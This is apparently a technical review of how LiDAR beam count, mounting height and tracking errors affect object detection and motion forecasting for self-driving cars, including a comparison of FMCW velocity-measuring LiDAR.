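The team recorded a car, an SUV, an e-bike and a bicycle on a straight campus road in Chengdu, using RoboSense sensors with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams. They mounted the sensors one after another on the same 1.5-metre bracket and repeated each drive at 10 kilometres per hour. Each sensor therefore recorded a separate pass, with the same road, targets and viewpoint.

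The 80-beam and 128-beam sensors each have 77 beams below the horizon, and corresponding beams differ in angle by at most 0.07 degrees. The other 3 beams of the 80-beam sensor and the other 51 of the 128-beam sensor point upwards. When the sensors are 1.5 metres above the ground, these upward beams pass over a car of the same height, so both sensors put nearly the same number of points on the car at every distance.

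The 80-beam sensor concentrates its beams, which puts 43 of them on a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. If the beams were spread evenly over the same field of view, the numbers would be 14, 7 and 4.

Cui and colleagues then trained CenterPoint and SECOND separately for each sensor. The table shows CenterPoint's results for cars: the percentage found within 2 metres of their true position, the average IoU of the matched boxes in percent, and those boxes' average position error in metres.

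| Sensor | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 beams | 90 / 85 / 0.11 | 90 / 85 / 0.11 | 100 / 83 / 0.12 | 99 / 77 / 0.15 |
| 80 beams | 88 / 86 / 0.10 | 90 / 81 / 0.18 | 93 / 77 / 0.24 | 90 / 71 / 0.25 |
| 32 beams | 87 / 83 / 0.12 | 79 / 69 / 0.29 | 67 / 41 / 0.98 | – |
| 16 beams | 89 / 71 / 0.23 | 17 / 42 / 0.77 | – | – |

Cui and colleagues call the two largest sensors broadly comparable. This is fair for the SUV, the e-bike and the bicycle, but for the car beyond 20 metres, the 80-beam sensor's position errors are 60 to 100 percent larger than the other sensor's. The difference is similar with SECOND. The beams that reach the car are almost identical, so something else must cause the difference, perhaps the individual recordings or the training runs. Differences of this size between other sensors in the study could have the same causes.

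The team fitted a weighted regression to 47 combinations of sensor, class and distance, controlling for class and distance. Each additional effective beam was associated with an average IoU 0.177 percentage points higher for CenterPoint and 0.280 higher for SECOND. Position error was 1.5 millimetres lower per beam for CenterPoint and 2.6 lower for SECOND. These four associations are statistically significant, but the number of effective beams is not significantly associated with the share of targets found for either detector (p = 0.36 for CenterPoint and 0.11 for SECOND).

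For a car within 20 metres, the effective beam count ranges from 4.5 with the 16-beam sensor to 67.5 with the 80-beam one. Over that range, the regression implies an IoU gain of 11.2 points for CenterPoint and 17.6 for SECOND. The regression is linear, but the first few extra beams on a car improve IoU much more than later ones. CenterPoint's IoU rises from 71 to 83 between the 16-beam and 32-beam sensors, which only doubles the effective count, and from 83 to 86 with the far larger increase to the 80-beam sensor.

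The filtering may partly explain why beam count had only a weak link with finding targets. Cui and colleagues removed every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target, because annotators could not place a reliable box. This left 3,770 frames from the 128-beam sensor but only 1,145 from the 16-beam one. Richter and colleagues found that detectors needed 62 to 98 points to find half of the objects, so the filter removes many of the cases in which extra beams would determine whether a detector finds the target.

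The benchmark is also very narrow. Each sensor recorded only one pass of the e-bike and one of the bicycle, so training and test frames for these classes came from the same pass, often about 26 centimetres apart. The scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would find a different bicycle on another road.

Mounting a LiDAR higher can remove the advantage of concentrated beams. On a curved road, raising the 128-beam sensor from 1.5 to 2.5 metres cut the median number of points on the car from 3,248 to 611, while the 32-beam sensor's median rose from 254 to 332. From a height of 2.5 metres, a car 7.5 metres away lies about 8 to 18 degrees below the horizontal, so the 50 beams that the two large sensors concentrate in the first 5 degrees below the horizontal all pass over it. At that distance, the higher mounting cuts the effective count from 72 to 7 for both sensors, below the 32-beam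 sensor's 9. On the straight road, height made almost no difference to point counts far from the sensor.

This matters for self-driving cars because a roof LiDAR often sits higher than 1.5 metres. The concentrated layout helps more with distant traffic, where beams are scarce, than with nearby cars, which usually have enough points already.

### Why some changes of sensor cost 5 percent and others 40

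The results for real sensors are easier to reconcile when they use the same measure. The RESOLVE values again depend on the assumption that the published drops are relative to the detector's score on its own sensor.

| Study | Trained on → tested on | Approximate domain gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 128 → 64 beams | 4% |
| Richter and colleagues | 64 → 32 beams | 6% |
| Richter and colleagues | 32 → 64 beams | 6% |
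| Ding and colleagues | 128 → 16 beams | 33% |
| Ding and colleagues | 16 → 64 or 128 beams | 46% |

Halving or doubling the number of beams lowers detection performance by around 5 percent, while changing it by a factor of four or eight causes much larger losses. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger's claim that detectors tolerate moderate changes is about factors of two, so the 40 percent losses at larger factors don't contradict it. Eskandar and colleagues found a similar pattern in thinned KITTI scans, with a small gap for cars at 32 beams and a much larger one at 16.

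The size of the change in density doesn't fully explain how detectors perform. Detectors trained on KITTI scans thinned to 16 beams improved when they received all 64, whereas Voxel Mamba's performance fell by about 40 percent on denser scans. It probably fell because the beams of the sparse and dense sensors point in different directions, as with the simulated sensors in LiDAR-CS.

The 16-beam sensor in RESOLVE is also mounted lower than the other two. RESOLVE converted the boxes to each sensor's own coordinates, so unless it corrected for height, the road appears at a different level in the 16-beam data. Mismatches in ground level and intensity both lowered scores between nuScenes and Waymo, so either could add to the 40 percent losses in RESOLVE. The 17-centimetre height difference between the 64-beam and 128-beam sensors would matter much less.

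Switching LiDARs may hurt a detector even more when the sensor is fixed at the roadside. A fixed sensor's laser lines fall on the same strips of road in every frame, so the detector can learn that background in detail, but another sensor's lines fall in different places across the whole scene. On a moving car, the background changes constantly, so the detector has less chance to rely on it.

Some evidence suggests similar losses outside roadside detection. *GeLiFiSH* (2026) tests methods that pick out the points on moving objects, using HeLiMOS, a dataset with four different LiDARs. The learned methods did best on the denser sensors and on the one they had trained on, and their accuracy fell sharply on the 16-beam sensor. The 16-beam data was both sparse and in a pattern unfamiliar to the methods, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy retraining would recover.

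For detectors on a moving car, the Bosch recording remains the closest test, but it covers only one doubling and uses sensors from two makers. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) also compares several LiDARs for driving, but one measures surface speed directly, so the sensors differ in more than density. Recording with 16-beam and 64-beam sensors at the same height on one car, with the ground aligned and intensity removed, would show how much of RESOLVE's 40 percent comes from the number of beams.

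## Forecasters given real detections instead of curated tracks

The most widely used forecasting benchmarks mainly supply finished tracks and a map instead of sensor data, so they can't show the effect of beam count. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, lists Argoverse 2, Waymo Open Motion and INTERACTION among these benchmarks.

These curated tracks are much better than a single car could produce while driving. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Argoverse 2 tracks as combining satellite positioning, onboard sensing, offline processing and observations from several vehicles. A scene can include objects up to 250 metres from the recording car, some of them outside its sensors' range. Offline processing can also use later frames to correct earlier ones, which a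 car on the road can't do. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) calls such test conditions "clearly over-simplified and unrealistic" for systems that have to work on the road.

### Errors in perceived tracks

A forecaster can't predict paths for objects that the detector misses. A real detector also reports some objects that don't exist, and the forecaster predicts paths for those too. Boxes around real objects jitter from frame to frame, so a parked car can appear to move slowly.

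Broken tracks and swapped identities add to these errors. After a break, the newer track has only a short history, which makes speed and turning hard to estimate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding*, show an example of inaccurate detections breaking a track in two. They also point out that a detector sometimes draws an extra box beside a real car. The extra box has no history, so its predicted path can be badly wrong.

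### How a position error grows with time

A simple forecaster shows how these errors spread. Suppose it fits a straight line to n past positions, measured at times tᵢ with average t̄, and extends the line to a future time t*. If each measured position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of the predicted position has standard deviation

σ_pred = σ × √(1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

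For five positions 0.5 seconds apart, with the latest at time 0, the average time is −1 second and the squared deviations from it sum to 2.5. If each position has an error of σ, a prediction 3 seconds ahead has an error of σ × √(0.2 + 16/2.5), or 2.57σ. When σ is 0.2 metres, the prediction error is about 0.5 metres in each direction. Most of this comes from the error in the estimated speed, which is about 0.13 metres per second.

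The same jitter causes a much larger error when the history is short, 1.0 metre with only the last three positions and 1.8 metres with only the last two. A broken track, which shortens the history, can therefore add more error than the jitter alone.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the five positions, with weights of −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 from oldest to newest. If the tracker takes the newest position from a car in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, the prediction moves 6.3 metres sideways. The same mistake at the middle position moves it 0.7 metres.

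The formula assumes independent errors, and correlation between them can raise or lower the prediction error. If all five positions are off by the same 0.2 metres, the estimated speed is correct and the prediction is also off by 0.2 metres. If the error drifts steadily from −0.2 to +0.2 metres, the drift looks like motion and the prediction is off by 0.8 metres. If the errors are random and their correlation shrinks by a constant factor each time step, the prediction error rises to 0.57 metres for a factor of 0.5 and falls to 0.39 metres for a factor of 0.9.

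LiDAR errors are probably correlated in both of these ways. A detector that receives points only from a car's rear may place the box too far back in every frame, which does little harm to the forecast. When the car turns and its side comes into view, the box may shift, and the forecaster can treat the shift as movement by the car.

These numbers give a rough idea of how sensor density could affect a forecast. In the campus recordings by Cui and colleagues, CenterPoint's average position error for a car 20 to 40 metres away was 0.11 metres with the 128-beam sensor and 0.29 metres with the 32-beam one. Multiplied by 2.57, these errors become about 0.3 and 0.7 metres, though a good forecaster would do better than a straight line.

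### Scoring forecasts when the detector misses objects

Forecasters given curated tracks all predict paths for the same objects, but with real detections, each pipeline finds a different set. ADE and FDE are computed only for the objects that the detector found, so a pipeline whose detector misses the hard cases can appear to produce better forecasts.

| Car | With detector A | With detector B |
|---|---|---|
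| Parked nearby | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Parked, partly hidden | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Driving straight ahead | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Braking, far away | 2.4 | missed |
| Turning, far away | 3.0 | missed |
| Average over detected cars | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The forecasts based on detector B are worse for every car it found, yet its average is less than half of detector A's.

One remedy is to compare pipelines at a fixed recall, setting each detector's confidence cut-off so that it finds the same share of objects, for example 60 percent. In the table, 60 percent is three cars. If detector A is most confident about the first three, its average falls to 0.37 metres and it correctly ranks ahead. But if its most confident detections include the turning car, it could still rank behind.

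The choice of recall can also change how detectors rank. Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts based on several detectors, all run on nuScenes. At 60 percent recall, FreeAnchor led to a slightly lower FDE than CenterPoint, at 1.04 metres against 1.05. At 80 percent, CenterPoint was ahead, at 1.09 metres against 1.15. PointPillars and SSN never reached 80 percent recall, so they have no score at that level.

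Evaluating at a fixed recall also rewards pipelines that rank parked cars first. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a baseline that assumes nothing moves. More than 60 percent of the cars in nuScenes are parked. At 60 percent recall, the baseline beat every real forecaster in the comparison, with an ADE of 0.38 metres against 0.58 for the best published model.

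Peri and colleagues therefore extended average precision to cover both detection and forecasting. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected current position and the predicted final position are both close enough to the true ones. They average the score over the usual nuScenes distance limits for the current position and over limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres for the final one. Missed cars lower this score, so detector B in the invented example could reach at most 60.

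The forecasting mAP is the equally weighted average of this score for stationary cars, cars moving in a straight line, and cars moving in other ways, so parked cars don't dominate. The baseline that assumes no motion scored 66.3 for stationary cars and zero for the other two groups, for an average of 22.1. A real forecaster that had done worse than this baseline on ADE scored 31.5.

Later studies changed the distance limits, the time horizon and the objects included, so forecasting mAP values from different papers are rarely comparable.

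### Tracking errors without detection errors

Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the effect of errors in linking detections without changing the detected positions. Using Lyft's dataset of 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, they trained three networks to predict 5 seconds ahead from 1 second of history. All three received an overhead image of the scene showing the map and the past positions of all road users. One network had no information about which positions belonged to the same car, while the other two received that information in different forms.

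| Network | ADE / FDE, curated tracks | ADE / FDE, real tracker |
|---|---|---|
| No tracks | 1.38 / 2.58 | 1.38 / 2.58 |
| Tracks drawn into the image | 1.33 / 2.56 | 1.48 / 3.01 |
| Tracks as a separate input | 1.35 / 2.55 | 1.49 / 2.99 |

With curated tracks, knowing which positions belonged to the same object lowered ADE by about 3 percent. When Trabelsi and colleagues replaced those tracks with the output of a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition, FDE rose by 17 to 18 percent for the two networks that use tracks, and both did worse than the network without tracks. They did not retrain the networks on the tracker's output, so the increase reflects the unfamiliar kind of input as well as the tracker's errors.

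Tracks helped most in dense traffic, where another road user was within 4 metres, but the real tracker also harmed forecasts most there. For moving cars in dense traffic, ADE was 2.18 metres with the real tracker's output drawn into the image and 2.06 metres without any tracks.

The team also added artificial identity switches. Tracks stopped being useful once about 0.8 percent of them contained a switch, and at 1 percent, the ADE of the network with tracks as a separate input rose from 1.35 to 1.49 metres. This increase is surprisingly large, because if only 1 in 100 tracks was wrong, each would need an extra error of about 14 metres to produce it. The switches were random, so some may have joined cars that were far apart, which a real tracker would seldom do.

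### Replacing detections, tracks and maps

Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, replaced more of the input. They gave AgentFormer, a forecaster trained on curated nuScenes tracks, the output of real detectors and trackers without retraining it. AgentFormer received 2 seconds of history and predicted five paths over 6 seconds. The researchers matched each detected vehicle to a real one within 2 metres and scored forecasts only for vehicles that later moved.

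The table shows the LiDAR results, all from the same 32-beam sensor. ADE and FDE are in metres for the best of the five paths, and the miss rate uses a 4-metre threshold. The share of missed objects is calculated from the published error counts.

| Source of the tracks | Objects missed | Position error (m) | Forecasting mAP | ADE | FDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated positions and identities | 0% | 0 | 34.3 | 1.89 | 3.98 | 35.9% |
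| Curated positions, tracker's identities | 0% | 0 | 31.7 | 1.93 | 4.02 | 36.3% |
| CenterPoint | 49% | 0.24 | 11.2 | 2.10 | 4.35 | 41.3% |
| VoxelNext | 51% | 0.26 | 9.6 | 2.13 | 4.41 | 42.6% |
| Megvii with AB3DMOT tracker | 61% | 0.32 | 8.9 | 2.36 | 4.41 | 38.2% |

With CenterPoint's tracks, the forecasting mAP fell by two thirds while ADE rose by only 12 percent. Much of this gap must come from the missed objects, which lower the mAP but don't count towards ADE. The miss rate is even more misleading. Megvii missed the most objects and placed its boxes least accurately, yet had the lowest miss rate of the three detectors. With one camera-based tracker, which missed two thirds of the objects, the miss rate was 35.3 percent, slightly better than with perfect tracks.

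Replacing only the identities lowered forecasting mAP by just 2.6 points, even though the tracker switched identities 165 times. This seems to contradict Trabelsi and colleagues, who found that a few switches ruined the benefit of tracking.

The two studies used different forecasters, but the kind of identity switch may matter more. Xu and colleagues also added artificial errors to the curated tracks, but switched identities only between vehicles close to each other. Neighbouring vehicles often move at similar speeds in the same direction, so a forecaster given the wrong vehicle's history can still make a reasonable prediction. Of the four kinds of error they tested, identity switches did the least harm and misplaced positions did the most, with missed and false objects in between.

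If forecasts depend mainly on accurate positions, Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger's advice to use dense training data even for a sparse sensor could be wrong for a detector that feeds a forecaster. But the ranking of errors depends on how much of each the researchers added, and there is no obvious way to equate a number of missed cars with centimetres of position error. A box of the wrong size also does little harm to a forecast if its centre is right.

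Xu and colleagues also gave AgentFormer an empty map, and its forecasting mAP fell from 38.8 to 5.7. Retraining with empty maps raised it to 28.9, so about 70 percent of the loss came from the unfamiliar input and the rest from the missing information. With a map that another network had estimated from camera images, mAP was 6.6 without retraining and 30.2 with it, barely better than with an empty map. The experiment with detections didn't include retraining, so it doesn't measure how much of the drop caused by real detections a forecaster could learn to avoid.

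### Training on perceived tracks

Zhang and colleagues trained the same forecaster twice on nuScenes, once with curated histories and once with histories from CenterPoint and a simple tracker, and tested both versions on the same tracker output. At 60 percent recall, training on the tracker's histories reduced the error 3 seconds ahead from 1.49 metres to 1.19, and from 3.60 to 2.91 for cars that did not travel in a straight line. Since both versions had the same test input, about a fifth of the error came from training on curated histories.

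Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2024), in *Valeo4Cast*, applied the idea to a stronger forecaster and won that year's Argoverse 2 challenge for forecasting from sensor data. Their pipeline combined LiDAR detectors, the AB3DMOT tracker and the MTR forecaster. They trained MTR first on more than 1,300 hours of curated vehicle tracks, then on the challenge dataset's curated tracks. Finally, they ran their own detectors and tracker on the training scenes, matched each resulting track to a real object, and trained MTR to predict the object's actual future path from that track.

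This last step raised the forecasting mAP on the validation scenes from 43.3 to 63.0 and reduced ADE from 1.97 to 0.60 metres. The 1,300 hours of extra data made almost no difference, as the pipeline scored 62.9 mAP without them.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to detection errors. *Valeo4Cast* notes that the final training also adapts MTR to new types of trajectory. MTR had learned mainly from moving vehicles, while the challenge covers 26 classes, including traffic cones and signs. A separate rule that adds a stationary path to every prediction improved the result by another 8.4 points.

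The team trained its detectors on only a tenth of the training scenes to save effort. This may have helped, because a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on scenes it has trained on, and tracks from those scenes would be unrealistically clean. Most of the tracks came from scenes that were new to the detectors, so their errors were probably closer to those in the test.

The pipeline scored 63.8 on the test set against the runner-up's 50.5, although the runner-up had better detection and tracking scores and used cameras as well as LiDAR. A forecaster that has learned to handle its detector's errors can apparently make up for a somewhat worse detector. But the two entries differ in many other ways, so the leaderboard doesn't isolate this effect.

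In November 2026, Salehi and colleagues tested five newer transformer forecasters on Argoverse 2 tracks with artificial noise added. Two of the models rank among the top ten on the benchmark. The models performed fairly well with noise that imitates a car's own sensors and grows with distance. They did much worse with noise that imitates positions received by radio from other vehicles, which include the sender's error about its own location. In the worst case, their errors grew sixfold.

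Retraining on noisy tracks limited the increase in error to a factor of 1.2, or 1.5 when the noise was stronger than in training. Smoothing the input tracks with a Kalman filter, which assumes steady motion, still left errors up to four times as large.

The models may tolerate simulated sensor noise partly because its errors are independent from frame to frame. If each of the 50 past positions in an Argoverse 2 track has an independent error of 0.2 metres, a straight line through them predicts the position 6 seconds ahead to within about 0.17 metres, because the errors largely cancel out. Errors that persist across frames would not cancel like this, so good results with independent noise are weak evidence that a forecaster can cope with a real detector.

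### Passing uncertainty to the forecaster

A tracker normally outputs a single position for each object and time step, even when two detections match the object almost equally well. Zhang and colleagues' forecasting network instead measures how well each new detection matches earlier ones, combines up to ten possible matches, and gives less weight to unreliable links. This reduced the error 3 seconds ahead to 1.11 metres, from 1.15 metres for a version that always chose the best match. Training on perceived tracks had reduced the error by 30 centimetres.

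A more explicit approach comes from Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*. They replace each past position with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean position μ and a covariance C that describes the uncertainty in each direction. If detection k has position μₖ, covariance Cₖ and probability wₖ of being the right match, then

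C = Σ wₖCₖ + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

The first sum is the uncertainty about where each detected object is, and the second is the uncertainty about which detection belongs to the track. If two equally likely detections are 2 metres apart, the second sum contributes a standard deviation of 1 metre along the line between them. It is zero when there is only one candidate detection.

During training, the researchers add noise that drifts over time, as real tracking errors do. They also train a second copy of the forecaster, the teacher, on clean tracks, and push the main model's predictions towards the teacher's. The table compares three forecasters on real tracker output from a street camera in Oxford, giving ADE in metres for the best of 20 predicted paths.

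| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter at test time | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Clean tracks with drifting noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Drifting noise and a teacher | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

All of these versions receive the Gaussian input, so the improvements in the table come from the training. In a separate test, giving VISTA uncertainty as input lowered its ADE from 0.72 to 0.67, and having it also output uncertainty lowered the ADE to 0.64. The kind of noise used in training made a larger difference, with an ADE of 0.92 for independent noise and 0.64 for drifting noise. This supports the concern about tests that use only independent errors.

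The forecasts' uncertainty estimates also became more accurate. When VISTA trained on clean tracks, the areas that should have contained the true position 95 percent of the time did so only 26 percent of the time. Training with drifting noise and a teacher raised this to 86 percent.

All of this evidence comes from pedestrians filmed by cameras. The method also sets each detection's uncertainty from its box size and the detector's confidence, which the researchers acknowledge is crude. With LiDAR, the number of points on an object might be a better guide, since it depends directly on distance and sensor density.

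### Pipelines and joint models

Some researchers avoid passing a tracker's output to a forecaster by training one network to both detect objects and forecast their motion. FutureDet, by Peri and colleagues, treats forecasting as detection by modifying CenterPoint to detect cars in future scans as well as the current one. For each future car, the network estimates the path back to the present and matches it to a car detected in the current scan. Several future positions can match the same current car, which gives that car several possible paths.

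On nuScenes, FutureDet reached a forecasting mAP of 33.5 for its most likely path 3 seconds ahead. A pipeline of CenterPoint, its tracker and the forecaster Trajectron++ scored 23.4. Peri and colleagues suggest that errors compound in such a pipeline, but extending each of CenterPoint's detections at its estimated speed scored 31.2. Since the same detections could produce a much better result, the problem was probably how Trajectron++ responded to imperfect tracks.

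FutureDet's advantage over the constant-speed forecast was in predicting moving cars. It scored 24.9 versus 21.2 for cars moving in a straight line, and 10.1 versus 6.5 for other moving cars. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026) bases a system for connected vehicles on FutureDet's design. Sharing LiDAR points between vehicles made the system's forecasts more accurate.

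Casas, Agro and colleagues (2024), in *DeTra*, compared pipelines and joint models more fairly by giving every model the same network for processing LiDAR. Their model, DeTra, starts with rough boxes from a small detector and assumes every object will stay where it is. It then corrects each object's current position and future path together in three rounds, using the LiDAR data, the map and the other objects. Each model received half a second of LiDAR data and predicted six paths over 5 seconds.

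The researchers also built two versions of each of three existing forecasters. One version received tracks from a separate detector and tracker, and the other trained together with the detector and used its internal features. The table shows a joint AP for detection and forecasting, followed by ADE in metres for the best of six paths at 80 percent recall. ADE is the average of separate scores for stationary and moving objects, so a model can't score well just by finding parked cars.

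| Model | Argoverse 2, separate | Argoverse 2, joint | Waymo, separate | Waymo, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath | 43.7 / 1.03 | 44.1 / 0.93 | 31.9 / 1.49 | 32.7 / 1.25 |
| LaneGCN | 41.9 / 0.86 | 39.2 / 0.82 | 30.4 / 1.03 | 25.1 / 0.96 |
| GoRela | 42.9 / 1.00 | 38.3 / 1.35 | 29.6 / 1.07 | 26.4 / 1.35 |
| DeTra | – | 50.0 / 0.55 | – | 37.1 / 0.59 |

DeTra was clearly the best on both datasets, and its repeated corrections seem to explain this better than joint training alone. Joint training helped MultiPath slightly, gave mixed results for LaneGCN and made GoRela worse. When each round of DeTra's corrections started again from the rough boxes instead of the corrected ones, its joint AP on Argoverse 2 fell from 50.0 to 44.6, close to the best of the other models.

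*Valeo4Cast* cites the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues as showing that separately trained modules outperform jointly trained ones, but that study's results were mixed. Using tracks from the joint camera model ViP3D, AgentFormer reached a forecasting mAP of 5.6, compared with ViP3D's own 2.1. It scored lower than UniAD, another joint camera model, when it used UniAD's tracks (6.9 against 9.4).

*Valeo4Cast*'s result is stronger evidence that a pipeline can compete if its forecaster trains on perceived tracks. Casas and colleagues did not compare DeTra with such a pipeline from the challenge, and the two papers use different scores, so it is unclear whether DeTra would have beaten Valeo4Cast.

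Recent designs continue to move away from conventional tracks. *ForeSight* (2025) uses forecasts to improve later detections, and argues that forcing a joint model to track objects can worsen its detections. *MASAR* (2026), a camera model, predicts each object's past path instead of taking it from a tracker. *HiMAP* (2026) aims to keep forecasting when the tracker fails.

### Which tests changed the sensor

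None of these experiments changed the number of LiDAR beams. Trabelsi et al. changed the tracker, and Salehi et al. added noise. Zhang et al. and Peri et al. compared detectors and forecasters on data from the same 32-beam sensor. *Valeo4Cast* used identical LiDAR data to compare results with and without training on perceived tracks.

Only Xu and colleagues varied the type of sensor, by including both camera-based and LiDAR-based trackers, but the two kinds of tracker also use different networks. Casas and colleagues tested two datasets with different LiDARs, but scored objects in an area 80 metres across for Argoverse 2 and 150 metres across for Waymo. They chose the larger area because Waymo's LiDAR is denser and reaches further, so the scores can't be used to determine which sensor leads to better forecasts.

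## Sensors compared by the forecasts they lead to

A sensor that improves detection doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Testing whether it does requires recording the same drives with several sensors and training a forecaster for each one. *4DLidarOpen*, a dataset from Tsinghua University and the LiDAR maker Hesai, comes closest to such a test. In its tests, the LiDAR with the lowest detection score led to the best forecasts.

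### Three LiDARs on one car in Beijing

The recording car carried five LiDARs and five cameras through two districts of Beijing, and the team compared three of the LiDARs. The OT128 spins and scans all the way around the car. The AT128 faces forward and scans the area ahead more densely. The third, a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW) LiDAR, also faces forward, and it measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from it.

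The team trained the same detector design separately for each sensor, and did the same with SparseDrive, a network that forecasts other road users' motion and plans the car's path. SparseDrive receives one second of sensor data and predicts the next three seconds. The table gives detection mAP, then errors in metres. The planning error is the distance between the planned end point and the recording car's actual end point, for the best of six plans.

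| Sensor | Detection mAP | ADE, best of six paths | FDE, best of six paths | FDE, one path | Planning FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT128 | 69.6 | 1.58 | 2.87 | 7.65 | 0.95 |
| OT128 | 64.9 | 1.98 | 3.61 | 9.91 | 1.01 |
| FMCW | 63.6 | 1.47 | 2.58 | 6.85 | 0.79 |

The FMCW sensor's ADE is 7.0 percent lower than the AT128's and 25.8 percent lower than the OT128's. *4DLidarOpen* attributes the lower error to the velocity measurements and concludes that better detection does not necessarily mean better forecasts.

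Both conventional sensors have a nominal 128 beams, but the AT128 scores almost 5 points higher in detection and its ADE is 20 percent lower. This ADE difference is nearly three times the one between the AT128 and the FMCW sensor, and velocity measurements can't explain it because neither conventional sensor makes them.

The detection and forecasting scores also cover different objects. Traffic cones are one of the five classes in the detection score, and the AT128 reached an AP of 66.5 for them, against 35.8 for the FMCW sensor. That difference adds about 6 points to the AT128's lead in mAP, which is as much as the whole lead. The forecasting score includes only objects that move faster than 1 metre per second, which excludes cones. The ranking may therefore change partly because the FMCW sensor is bad at detecting cones, which matters little for forecasting.

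### How a LiDAR can measure speed

Instead of timing the echo of a pulse, an FMCW LiDAR sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light, as Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026), in *AevaScenes*, explain. The returning light differs in frequency for two reasons: the outgoing beam has changed during the light's journey, and the target's motion shifts the frequency of the reflection (the Doppler effect). A common design raises the frequency and then lowers it at the same rate S, which gives two frequency differences:

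f_up = 2RS/c − 2v/λ,  f_down = 2RS/c + 2v/λ

Here R is the distance, v the speed at which the target approaches, c the speed of light and λ the wavelength. Adding the two equations gives the distance, and subtracting them gives the speed. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, a speed of 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by about 1.3 megahertz.

The measured speed includes the motion of the sensor's own car, which software has to remove. In *POD*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran CenterPoint on data from a 128-line FMCW sensor. Its AP for pedestrians was 65.8 without velocity, 52.8 with the raw velocity and 74.0 with the corrected velocity.

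The sensor measures only motion along its line of sight. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, it measures 10 if the car is driving straight away, 5 if the car is moving at 60 degrees to the line of sight, and 0 if the car is crossing at a right angle, the same as for a parked car. Software can recover the sideways motion if the laser hits the car from sufficiently different angles. Narasimhan and colleagues' tracking method requires a spread of at least 8 degrees, and a 4.6-metre car seen from the side spans that angle only within about 33 metres. Farther away, the software has to infer the direction of travel from the car's orientation or its track.

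Measuring speed directly can help a forecaster more than adding laser points. *Doppler velocity-based algorithm for Clustering and Velocity Estimation of moving objects* (2021) reports an error of about 0.1 metres per second for an object's velocity with an FMCW sensor, which adds 0.3 metres to the error of a forecast 3 seconds ahead. Without that measurement, a detector has to calculate speed from a car's positions in two sweeps, a tenth of a second apart. If each position has an independent error of 0.2 metres, the speed is off by about 2.8 metres per second and the forecast by 8.5 metres. To match the FMCW sensor, the detector would have to locate the car to within 7 millimetres, which extra laser points are unlikely to achieve.

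This advantage shrinks quickly as the car stays in view. With a full second of positions, the same calculation gives a speed error of about 0.19 metres per second, only twice that of the direct measurement. Measuring velocity directly should therefore help most with road users that have just appeared. In one staged test in *4DLidarOpen*, the FMCW setup detected a crossing e-bike in the second frame and the conventional one in the sixth, 0.4 seconds later.

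Narasimhan and colleagues tested the same FMCW sensors with and without velocity, though for detection rather than forecasting. With a single sweep, velocity raised CenterPoint's AP for moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away from 33 to 67. With five sweeps, the gain across four detectors was only 1 to 5 points. Extra sweeps reduced the benefit less when networks estimated how each point moves. With two or five sweeps, velocity still reduced their error by 24 percent within 100 metres and 57 percent beyond 200 metres. Four of the five authors work for Aeva, which makes the sensors.

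There is some direct evidence that measured velocity improves forecasts, but it comes from radar. *LiRaNet* (2020) added radar, which also measures speed along the line of sight, to a forecaster that used LiDAR and a map. On nuScenes, this reduced the error in 3-second forecasts for moving objects by about 13 percent. Radar also adds its own detections, so velocity may not account for the whole gain.

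### Does velocity explain the Beijing result?

The Beijing team did not train SparseDrive on FMCW data with the velocity removed. The FMCW sensor's 7 percent lead over the AT128 therefore combines the effect of velocity with the effects of every other difference between the two sensors.

They did remove velocity in a related test, in which networks predict how far the contents of each cell in an overhead grid will move in the next second. The table shows the average error in metres for cells whose contents move faster than 5 metres per second.

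| Network | OT128 | AT128 | FMCW without velocity | FMCW with velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionNet | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| STI | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| PriorMotion | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Adding velocity lowers the FMCW sensor's error by 13, 16 and 7 percent in the three networks. This is the best evidence in the dataset that velocity helps to predict motion, because nothing else changes. However, in two of the networks the AT128 without velocity does about as well as the FMCW sensor with it, so velocity roughly makes up for the FMCW sensor's poorer scan there.

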